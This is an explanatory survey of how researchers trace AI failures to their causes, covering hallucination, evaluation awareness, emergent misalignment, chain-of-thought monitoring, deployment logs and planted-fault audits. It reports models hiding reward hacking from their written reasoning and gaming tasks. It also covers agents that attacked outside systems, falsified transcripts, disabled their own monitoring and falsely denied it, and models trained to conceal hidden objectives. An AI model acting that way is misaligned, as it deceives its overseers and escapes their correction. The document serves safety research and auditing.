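Hallucination has at least two well-supported explanations, one inside the model and one in its training. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes the internal one, based on a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, this model tends to reply that it can't answer a question, but a "known entity" signal suppresses that tendency when the model recognises a name. It answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but replies that it doesn't know when asked about Michael Batkin,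 a name the researchers invented.

A hallucination can occur when the model recognises a name but knows little else about the person. The signal for a known answer switches off the refusal, and the model fills the gap with something plausible. When the researchers tested this by activating the signal artificially, the model claimed quite consistently that Michael Batkin plays chess, according to Anthropic's shorter account.

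Other researchers had already found a similar mechanism in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They could steer it to make the model refuse questions about famous people or invent details about unknown ones. They found the relevant features in the base model, before chat training, but the same features also affected refusals in the chat model. This suggests that the original training produced the recognition signal and that chat training later connected it to refusal. Comparing the two models is about as close as this kind of evidence gets to identifying a training step, and it requires access to both versions.

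*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers the other explanation. It first addresses why a model would produce falsehoods even before any training as an assistant. The paper argues that a model that produced only true statements could also be used to sort true statements from false ones, so producing only true statements must be at least as hard as sorting. Some facts have no pattern that would help with the sorting. A person's birthday, for example, doesn't follow from anything else about them, so a model that hasn't learned the date can only guess.

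*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already estimated the hallucination rate for models whose probabilities match how often things are true. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, the rate should be close to the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, even if that text contains no errors. The reasoning is similar to estimating how many species a survey missed. If many species turned up only once, many more probably did not turn up at all. By this estimate, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

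Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure therefore gains 0.3 points on average by guessing and can't lose any. If tests deducted *c* points for a wrong answer, a guess with probability *p* of being right would earn *p* − (1 − *p*)*c* points on average, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of one point, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of three points, more than 75% sure. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight well-known benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. It adds that reward signals based on people's preferences have a similar effect, because people often prefer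 confident answers.

These explanations mostly answer different questions. When Claude invents a fact about one person but admits ignorance about another, the recognition signal can explain the difference. Training can't, because it was the same in both cases. But training is needed to explain why one model guesses when a differently trained model would decline. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) also treats the statistical explanation as complementary to others, including a proof that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. That proof is relevant to whether developers could ever eliminate hallucination, but it doesn't explain why one model hallucinates more than another.

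The two accounts may also be linked. If training doesn't penalize wrong guesses, it does little to correct a recognition signal that switches off refusal too easily. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model with different penalties for wrong answers, then comparing their recognition signals and refusals. If both turned out the same, that would be evidence against the link, though each account might still be right about something else.

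Later results support parts of both accounts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5. It gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score was slightly lower, though the difference was within the margin of error. A test that counted only correct answers would have shown an improvement. This pattern is consistent with what Kalai and colleagues' argument implies for a model that guesses more readily, but the result doesn't show why Mythos 5.1 does so.

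The recognition signal doesn't explain every hallucination. *Entity Recognition Feature Steering in Gemma 2 2B* extended the steering experiments to other languages and found that, in Arabic, the model sometimes confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. The model correctly treated the tower as familiar. It had either learned the wrong location or couldn't retrieve the right one in Arabic, so repairing the recognition signal would not have fixed the error.

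### Weakening the signs of a test

To find out whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, researchers can make the test more realistic, but this usually changes the situation too. Steering changes the model's internal activations instead, so the prompt can stay the same. For Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), researchers weakened 14 activation patterns related to fiction, suspicion or testing. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, including one labelled "fake or suspicious content". The researchers made the other four by comparing activations on contrasting prompts, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real one.

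The main test used 100 prompts that gave the model a chance to misbehave. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Weakening any of the patterns made it mention tests less often. Weakening some of them had no effect on misbehaviour, while weakening most of the others raised it to between 1% and 5%, and the highest rate was 8% to 9%. The researchers also disturbed ten random features with the same strength, which produced no misbehaviour. This makes it unlikely that the misbehaviour came merely from disturbing the model strongly.

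The 8% to 9% was the highest of 14 results on the same 100 prompts, so the figure for that pattern would probably be somewhat lower on new prompts. Anthropic also could not rule out that some of the patterns mixed evaluation awareness with something more directly related to good behaviour. In one scenario, the steered model deleted incriminating files without reasoning about it. It may no longer have suspected a test, or the steering may have impaired its thinking. If the first explanation is right, the unsteered model, which had refused without ever mentioning a test, may have recognised the test without saying so.

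A comparison with its predecessor, Sonnet 4, suggests that the tests measured more than Sonnet 4.5's ability to recognise them, though some readers concluded that they measured only that. Sonnet 4 misbehaved on about 11% of the main test's prompts, so recognition might explain much of the improvement there. But in a test about sabotaging research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more than 40% of the time, and steering raised Sonnet 4.5's rate from zero to only a few percent. In a test about financial crimes, the rate stayed at zero. Steering may weaken recognition without removing it, so these figures could understate the effect of recognition, but they fit Anthropic's conclusion that recognition explains only part of the good behaviour.

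An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, saved during training, was more sensitive to steering, and when steered it misbehaved more than Sonnet 4 in some cases. Anthropic took this as evidence that the model's behaviour had also improved in ways unrelated to evaluation awareness. In longer audits, the steered model's misbehaviour was mostly passive. It went along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios but did not pursue harmful goals of its own.

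Recognising a test affects the behaviour of some newer models more than others. Anthropic's researchers repeated the experiment on Mythos Preview and found that weakening signs of evaluation awareness increased deceptive behaviour more than it had in other recent models. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* notes that the increase in misbehaviour was especially in cooperating with human misuse. Anthropic reports that the internals of the later Claude Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had so far had only modest effects on its behaviour. An accurate probe for evaluation awareness would therefore be a poor guide to how far to trust a test result, unless researchers also measured how the model's behaviour changed when they weakened the signal.

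### From bad training data to a "toxic persona"

In one case, researchers connected an internal pattern to the data that had activated it. Other researchers had trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. This effect, in which narrow training makes a model misbehave broadly, is called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a team at OpenAI reproduced it with several other kinds of bad training data, then used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's activations before and after the training.

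Strengthening feature number 10 made the original model misbehave more than strengthening any other feature the team examined. In the original training text, the feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. The team also read what the model wrote when they strengthened the feature, and found it consistently linked to prompts involving distinct characters. They concluded that it represented a simulated character with consistent traits, and called it the "toxic persona". They could also use the feature to predict whether a model would show emergent misalignment.

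The connection to training data is unusually strong because the team supplied the data. The original and retrained models differed only in that extra training, so the bad examples were the root cause relative to the original model. A few hundred harmless training examples were enough to restore good behaviour, which also points to the data. The toxic persona helps explain why examples of bad code would affect answers about anything else, which the training comparison alone does not explain.

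The origin of the persona is less certain. The quotations suggest that the model learned it from characters in its original training text, but showing this would require training a new model without such text. Narrow training may also have broad effects without involving the persona. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes open models trained in settings where they could cheat to earn rewards. The models consistently learned to cheat, but they misbehaved more broadly in only some of the tests.

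### What models write about their reasoning

A model's written reasoning can describe its computations accurately, leave parts out or make them up. The shorter account of Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku includes examples from arithmetic. When the model worked out the square root of 0.64, its internal computation contained the intermediate step it wrote down. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of one. When a user suggested an answer, it sometimes worked backwards, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to that answer. Finding no trace of a calculation is weaker evidence than finding the backward steps, because the researchers' tools captured only part of the computation.

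Even so, written reasoning is often informative. In DeepMind's shutdown tests, it suggested the ambiguity that the researchers then removed. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations, calls written reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety.

A model's written reasoning can be fragile as evidence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalized the model's written reasoning for shortcuts. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

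*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. The 61% refers to how often words related to cheating appeared in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions *increased* by 26%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the figures for every 100 shortcuts at the start are as follows.

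| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 88.8 | 80.1 |
| Not mentioned | 11.2 | 45.9 |
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |

On this assumption, shortcuts missing from the model's written reasoning roughly quadrupled, while those mentioned there fell by only about 10%. The number of suspicious words fell much more, which would be mainly because the model wrote less about each shortcut. Anyone who judged the training by those words would have concluded that the penalty had greatly reduced cheating, when cheating had become more common.

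In a similar run, Google removed the grader's access to the reasoning, and the amount of talk about cheating stayed roughly constant. Pressure on the reasoning is therefore the likely root cause of the silence about cheating, though not necessarily of the cheating itself.

Misleading reasoning can also arise when nobody penalises talk of cheating. In the experiments with open models, the researchers sometimes added a common penalty for moving too far from the model's original behaviour. Models trained with this penalty learned to cheat while writing as though they were solving the problem properly. This may be because honest-looking reasoning was closer to what the original model would have written. Broader misbehaviour was more common without the penalty, so the models with the most misleading reasoning did not behave worst overall.

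Newer models may make written reasoning less useful even if developers avoid these mistakes. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling the content of its reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was also strong at this, but nobody noticed at its release because the relevant benchmark did not exist yet. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that the company's ability to rely on monitoring written reasoning is "progressively diminishing". It adds that OpenAI's Astra can accomplish more without written reasoning than an earlier model could. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* says that the company is preparing in case it loses this source of evidence.

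Internal evidence can show some of what the written reasoning leaves out. *Section 4a*, from the same online summary of Mythos Preview's system card, reports that features related to breaking rules and concealment were regularly active while the model did something forbidden, even when its reasoning gave no sign of this. The active features show that the model represented these concepts, but a model can represent concealment because it is hiding something or because it is considering whether its action might look like concealment. Steering these features would help show whether they contributed to the action.

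Investigators can also test a motive without relying on the model's written reasoning or its internals. *Why Do Models Task Game* studied task gaming, in which a model gets credit for a task without doing what the user wanted. The researchers changed what DeepSeek v4 Pro believed about oversight, the grader's ability and partial credit, and found that each belief affected how often it gamed tasks. If a model had written that it was only trying to help the user, this result would be good reason to doubt that the explanation was complete.

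### Misleading interpretability results

Errors in interpretability results can be hard to notice because a clear label or a striking demonstration is persuasive. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) found that part of an early language model could seem to represent one simple concept in one collection of texts and a different concept in another. Researchers who had looked at only the first collection would have been confident in the wrong label. OpenAI's team reduced this risk for the toxic persona by checking training documents, prompts and the steered model's answers, which would be unlikely to agree by accident.

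Tools that describe activations in words have a similar problem. Anthropic trained a version of Mythos Preview to summarize activations, and *White-Box Interpretability* warns that the summaries may contain fabrications. The researchers treated a concept as solid evidence if it appeared consistently in the summaries for many positions in a text. That should catch random fabrications, but a tool with a systematic bias could produce the same error at every position.

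Published results are also a selected sample. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that its method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. Its explanation of hallucination may be right for the cases they traced but unrepresentative, since computations that are easy to trace may differ from the rest.

Steering has side effects. In the experiments on Gemma 2 2B, strengthening features for Arabic to at least three times their normal level made words in German, Spanish, Polish and Dutch appear in the output. The features were evidently entangled with other languages. A researcher who saw only that the model's answer had changed might have attributed the change to the intended feature alone.

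A more serious objection is that an experiment can change the behaviour exactly as expected and still identify the wrong cause. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that changing a pattern can activate a pathway the model does not normally use, so that the behaviour changes even though the pattern played no part in it originally. This is the reverse of the problem with back-up causes, where removing a real cause has no visible effect because another takes over.

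Wu and colleagues (2024) argued in a reply that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because even intuitive and desirable explanations could qualify. They also argued that the examples found in practice resulted from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their method, though they credited the examples with advancing the field. Makelov and colleagues had not claimed that such interventions are always misleading, and they included a successful case. The dispute is therefore mainly about how often the problem occurs and how to recognise it.

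One way to reduce the risk is to check whether the pattern also changes when nobody is steering the model. Anthropic had some evidence of this kind for Sonnet 4.5. During training, the "fake or suspicious content" feature became more active on tests for misbehaviour, and weakening it in the finished model increased misbehaviour. Anthropic concluded that the feature's increased activity was probably partly responsible for the fall in misbehaviour on those tests. That conclusion is more secure than one based on steering alone, but it doesn't show which part of training made the feature more active.

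## Deployment logs

Deployment logs include failures that nobody noticed or reported. They contain the model's answers and tool calls, sometimes its written reasoning, and usually the date, model version and settings of each conversation. Other methods also use these logs, such as OpenAI's replays of old conversations through a new model. But a popular product generates far more records than people could read, and most of them contain no failure.

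### Finding failures in millions of records

The simplest way to study deployment logs is to read a random sample, but this can easily miss rare failures. If a failure occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations, about 37% of samples of 10,000 would contain no cases. Investigators therefore often focus on conversations where they expect failures. OpenAI's LASER, for example, combines simple statistical classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the conversations most worth evaluating.

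A sample that favors suspicious conversations overstates how common failures are, but investigators can correct for this if they set the selection rates themselves. If they read one in 10 of the conversations that a classifier flags as suspicious and one in 1,000 of the rest, each failure in the first group counts as 10 and each failure in the second counts as 1,000. The estimate can still be imprecise, because a single failure found in the second group adds 1,000 to the total.

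Clustering can reveal failures that nobody has thought to look for. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes Anthropic's system for studying how people use its assistant. According to Willison's weblog, Claude summarises conversations, sorts them into clusters and analyses the clusters. A cluster in which users keep asking a coding agent to rerun its tests would be worth investigating even if nobody had suspected a problem. However, this method can only reveal failures that appear in the summaries, and a summary of a conversation about tax would probably leave out an odd metaphor.

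Companies can also have a model grade every record. AI News' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* reports that OpenAI's monitor reviewed tens of millions of records of internal coding agents in about five months. No conversations triggered alerts at the highest severity level. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts and went to people for review, and many of those came from OpenAI's own red teaming.

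Once investigators have a count, they can compare groups of users by date, language, product or setting. As with user reports, a jump in failures after an update suggests that the update caused them, and failures confined to one tool suggest a fault in that tool. But the groups may differ in other ways. For example, people who choose an unusual setting may also ask unusual questions. If the company assigns the setting to users at random, most of these other differences should even out.

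### How many flags are false

A grader that is almost always right can still produce mostly false alarms when failures are rare. In this hypothetical example, a grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of good outputs. The table shows the results it would give on 100,000 outputs if the failure were rare and if it were common.

| | Rare failure | Common failure |
|---|---|---|
| True failures | 10 | 1,000 |
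| Failures flagged | 9 | 900 |
| Good outputs flagged | 100 | 99 |
| All flags | 109 | 999 |
| Share of flags that are false | 92% | 10% |

Both columns use the same grader. When failures are rare, there are so many good outputs that wrongly flagging even a tiny fraction of them produces more flags than the failures do.

Counting all 109 flags as failures would overestimate the failure rate about elevenfold. Changes in the true rate are also hard to detect. If it doubled to 20 per 100,000, the number of flags would rise by only about 8%, from 109 to 118.

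Analysts can subtract the false flags they expect, but they need to know the false-flag rate very precisely. If the true rate were 0.11%, the grader would produce about 119 flags, and an analyst who assumed 0.1% would estimate 21 failures instead of 10. To tell those rates apart reliably, the analyst would have to run the grader on several hundred thousand outputs known to be good.

Another grader could check the first grader's flags. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first grader's, about 8 true flags would remain and almost no false ones. But two graders built on the same model tend to make mistakes on the same outputs. If the second grader repeated half of the first one's false flags, 50 false flags would remain alongside the 8 true ones, so 86% of the remaining flags would still be false.

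OpenAI's monitor must flag good records much less often than the hypothetical grader does. At a false-flag rate of 0.1%, 20 million records would have produced about 20,000 alerts instead of 1,000. But a stricter threshold usually misses more failures. AI News reports that the monitor did better than employees' reports of problems, but we can't tell from that comparison how many failures both missed.

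False flags can also suggest the wrong cause. If a grader mistakes a villain's lines in a story for real threats, it will flag novelists more often than other users. Anyone comparing groups would then wrongly blame whatever settings novelists tend to use.

### The goblin investigation

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation that led from complaints and logs to a reward signal. Beginning with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The habit was mostly harmless, and it hadn't shown up as a sudden change in an evaluation or training measurement.

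After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI began to check for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't look especially alarming at the time. The count confirmed that the researcher's examples were part of a wider increase, and the timing suggested a link to the launch. But the count couldn't show whether the cause was the new model or something else that had changed around then, such as the questions people were asking.

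The increase was bigger with GPT-5.4, and users noticed it too. This time OpenAI found a difference between groups of users. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Mentions per response were therefore about 26.7 times the average with this personality (66.7/2.5) and about 0.34 times the average without it (33.3/97.5), a ratio of about 78 to 1.

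OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. The comparison suggested that the cause was the system prompt for the Nerdy personality, which told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. But people who choose a nerdy assistant may also talk more about fantasy games, which could explain some of the difference. A third of the mentions came from responses without the Nerdy prompt, so the prompt could explain only part of the pattern.

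The habit had grown from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training its models to follow personality instructions was amplifying it. The company used Codex, its coding agent, to help compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

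This audit gave a reason why training would strengthen the habit, which the logs could not do. Both sets of outputs came from the same tasks, so the difference in scores couldn't be due to some tasks being easier or having more to do with fantasy. The 76.2% measures how consistently the reward favoured creatures, not how strongly. The outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have responded to that. Replacing only the creature words and scoring the outputs again would help separate the effect of those words from the effect of a playful style.

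The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, so OpenAI still had to explain why the model mentioned goblins without it. It tracked goblin mentions during training with and without the prompt, and both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably spread from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour. But something else in training could have raised both rates. A stronger test would be to train a second copy of the model without the reward and see whether the mentions still increased.

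The company also found that the habit could reinforce itself. Developers often reuse a model's outputs as examples for later training, so if the rewarded outputs mention goblins, the next round teaches the model to mention them more. A search of the training examples for GPT-5.5 found many containing "goblin" or "gremlin", and further investigation turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so somebody had to read the results of even a simple word search.

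The changes after OpenAI removed the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026 support both parts of the explanation. Mentions of goblins and gremlins fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking, as expected if the prompt had been triggering many of them. But GPT-5.5, which never launched with the personality, mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4, even in a comparison that excluded Nerdy responses. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress the habit.

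OpenAI removed the reward signal from training and filtered out training examples with creature words. If later models mention fewer goblins, it will be hard to tell how much each change contributed. An outside investigator with all of ChatGPT's logs but no access to training could have found the Nerdy prompt, but would probably have looked no further.

### Assigning blame from agent records

Failures are harder to trace when an agent takes dozens or hundreds of steps. Ordinary software often stops with an error message at the point where it fails, but *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that an agent can fail silently and only later produce a wrong or unsafe result. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether language models can read an agent's logs and find the step that went wrong.

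*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, which contains 184 labelled failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The paper defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Testing this directly would mean correcting the mistake and rerunning the task, but the three experts who labelled the failures judged them by reading the logs. Together they spent about 84 hours labelling, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

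The researchers showed GPT-4o the whole log at once, one step at a time, or in successively smaller halves. The whole log worked best for identifying the responsible agent, with 53.5% accuracy. One step at a time worked best for finding the decisive step, but was right only 14.2% of the time, compared with about 12% for random guessing. The models did better on aggregate questions. In the one system with enough failures to compare, all three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent cause of failure. A developer could use that result to decide which agent to improve first, even if many individual judgments were wrong.

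Newer models are much better at this. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) retested Who&When in October 2026. The table compares some of its results with the original results and with those from LongRCA Bench, a later benchmark with much longer logs.

| Test | Model | Correct agent or role | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
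| Who&When, 2025 | GPT-4o | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, short logs, 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Who&When, long logs, 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| LongRCA Bench, 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 51.1% | 24.1% |

The percentages for the long Who&When logs are all multiples of 1/28, so they seem to be based on only 28 cases. Opus 5 found the correct step in 10 of these and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in 11, which is too small a difference to show that either model is better.

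Zheng and colleagues also trained probes on the activations of seven small models. For Qwen 7B, a probe found the correct step in 47.6% of the short logs, while the best of three prompting methods found it in 14.3%. They conclude that models hold information about the failure that they don't express in their answers. The comparison favours the probe somewhat, because it was trained on labelled failures and could have picked up patterns in the benchmark, such as where in a log the decisive step usually is. But when the researchers steered the models' internals towards the step that received the most attention, Qwen 7B's own accuracy rose to 30.2%, which suggests that at least some of the information was usable.

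The labels are a weak point. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 failed runs, averaging 156 steps, for *LongRCA Bench*. When two people independently labelled the same run, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of the pairs of labels were more than 20 steps apart. Experts reviewed the disagreements and discarded unclear cases, so the final labels should be more reliable, but a model's answer that differs from the label isn't always wrong.

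*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) argues that many failures have no single correct label. In one example, an analyst thinks the agents should have searched the web first and blames the step where they didn't, while another thinks starting with code was acceptable and blames a later step. Expert annotators disagreed about which steps were at fault in up to about 60% of cases. When the researchers accepted several answers and sampled each model repeatedly, the models' answers matched the experts' much better than earlier benchmarks had suggested. Some of that improvement is expected, because both changes make a match easier. But the analysts do disagree, because they compare the failed run with different ideas of a correct one.

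Finding the step also doesn't show which part of the system was at fault. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, had people label the causes of 50 failures and assign the fault to a component such as the model, harness, environment or grader. The typical record was 286,000 tokens long, and models tended to settle on a plausible cause before they had examined all the evidence. Opus 4.8 scored 0.471 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Asking it to reconsider raised its score only to 0.479, but asking it to challenge its answer and look for evidence it hadn't read raised the score to 0.608. GPT-5.5 reached 0.569 with either request. On much shorter logs, where there was little left to find, the extra requests often led models to change a correct answer to a wrong one.

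### Logs that don't contain the cause

Better readers can't recover information missing from the log. Zhu and Pu (2026) tested this in *TelemetrySuffBench*, using artificial failures in a series of components that had to update a particular record, such as a customer's order. In the faulty runs, one component chose a valid reference to the wrong record. The later components followed the reference correctly, updated the wrong record and reported success. Only a final check detected the mistake.

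Five models then read different versions of the same logs. With the full version, they found the original mistake in 33.8% to 97.2% of cases, depending on the model. Other versions kept only general information, such as which component ran, in what order and whether it succeeded. With these, the models still detected nearly every failure but found its origin at most 0.5% of the time. When the researchers removed only the content of the components' decisions, no model found the origin. The researchers had designed the faults to stay hidden until late in the run, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary failures. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which Zhu and Pu cite, found that attribution improved by up to 76.5% with full records, including the agents' inputs, instead of outputs alone.

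Some of Zhu and Pu's logs were identical even though the mistakes had occurred in different places, so the only defensible answer was that the origin couldn't be determined from the log. When told to weigh the evidence first, three of the models named an unsupported cause less often, by 12.5 to 48.6 percentage points, while the other two named one every time.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends recording such cases as unresolved, and warns that combining several automated readers doesn't by itself make their verdicts reliable. It also advises investigators to rule out faults in the grader and the environment before blaming the agent. They can do this by rerunning the task with one controlled change. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) describes a similar method called DoVer, which changes an intermediate state of a failed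 run and checks whether the failure disappears. Investigators can then use the log to form a hypothesis and the rerun to test it. This works only if they can recreate the original situation, which may be impossible if the agent was using live websites that have since changed.

### Privacy, missing records and intent

Privacy rules limit what investigators can read. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains that the system extracts only general patterns and leaves out private or sensitive details, but an engineer who wants to reproduce a failure needs the exact conversation. A general pattern might show that agents misreport their tests more often in long sessions, but not whether the harness had deleted the record of the tests in any particular session.

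Even investigators with unusual access may have incomplete records. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, and the agreed questions did not include how the behaviour had arisen in training. The investigation therefore couldn't have traced the incident to a reward signal, however good the logs were.

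OpenAI first gave the researchers about 285 transcripts found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limitations of this selection, it supplied 1,196 from a broader search. METR estimates that the final collection covered a bit over 90% of the relevant activity, with small parts missing from most transcripts. The agents had partly falsified about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated.

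Most of the transcripts were too long for people to read, so the researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Without AI readers, they could not have covered this much material in the time they had. However, one AI reader overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. The AI readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents in the transcripts, which may have made the agents' conduct seem more innocent. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the incident. METR didn't notice it lying in its analysis but wasn't confident that it would have caught any lies.

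Outsiders usually see only the cases a company decides to publish. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, points out that OpenAI's disclosure framework is voluntary, so the company can withhold some incidents.

A complete log may still leave an agent's intent unclear. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports on two incidents from October in which agents weakened safety monitoring while carrying out other tasks. In both, the agent considered whether to keep the safeguards but took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. One agent then falsely told the user that it had not weakened them. OpenAI said this could be a "benign" kind of over-persistence, but that it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation".

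The records fit either an agent that was too eager to finish its task or one that preferred less oversight and found an excuse. The false denial doesn't show which, because the agent may not have known it was false. OpenAI is developing evaluations to test whether its models tend to evade monitoring. A useful comparison would be a task in which weakening the monitor doesn't help the agent finish. If agents weakened it just as often there, eagerness to finish would be a poor explanation.

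## Audits of models with a planted fault

Nobody knows the true cause of a real incident for certain, so nobody can score an investigator's answer. Researchers get around this by training a model to misbehave in a particular way, then asking investigators to find the planted fault without telling them what it is. The root cause, relative to the model before this extra training, is the training itself, and the researchers know exactly what it contained. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* uses planted faults to score AI investigators, and other studies have used them to compare kinds of evidence.

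Most of these audits ask investigators only to name the unwanted behaviour. Someone who reports that a model flatters its users gets full marks without explaining why it does so. The scores therefore measure how well a kind of evidence reveals a fault, and an investigator who has found the fault would often still need to find its root cause.

### A hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a blind audit that came closer to testing whether investigators could find a cause. They trained a model to do whatever it predicted would score highly with reward models, which supply the reward signal in training, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams with different access investigated the model and three found the objective. Some of their evidence came from inside the model. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg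 and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams identified the objective by inspecting active sparse autoencoder features, one of several techniques used in the audit.

Later work on a copy of this model shows how evidence can reveal a fault's symptoms but not what connects them. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small addition to a model, called an adapter, that makes the model describe its own behaviour when asked. They trained it on hundreds of models with known planted behaviours. Across 100 general questions, the copy's answers revealed 16 of its 52 known habits with the adapter and 2 without it. None of the answers mentioned the objective behind the habits, which was to please reward models. This may be partly because Shenoy and colleagues trained the adapter to report only one behaviour per model. A developer who trained away those 16 habits would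 probably leave the objective and the other 36 habits in place.

### AuditBench

Testing a tool on one model can't show whether it works in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents that describe the behaviour. They then trained each model not to admit the behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method. According to their March 2026 summary, models trained on documents admitted the behaviour in response to about 51% of test prompts before this training and about 2% after the stronger method.

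The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had another tool. Black-box tools use only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box tools use its internals. The agent investigated every model 16 times in each configuration. It ended each run with ten guesses, and a grader counted the run as a success if at least one was right. The table shows some of the results.

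| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Model continues many texts outside a chat (black-box) | 58.0% |
| Model writes many users' messages (black-box) | 53.2% |
| Model continues many answers from a given opening (black-box) | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri audits (black-box) | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

The March summary gives slightly different figures, about 37% for chat alone and over 50% for the best tools.

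In the three best configurations, a helper model wrote up to 100 varied inputs at a time and returned all the results. When the agent used the same techniques without the helper, it succeeded in 34.5% to 35.0% of runs, no better than with chat alone. The improvement therefore came from how widely and how well the inputs covered the possibilities.

White-box tools helped mainly on easier targets. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models trained on documents with the weaker concealment method, but made little difference for models trained on conversations with the same method. They lowered the rate by nearly four percentage points for both kinds of model with the stronger method.

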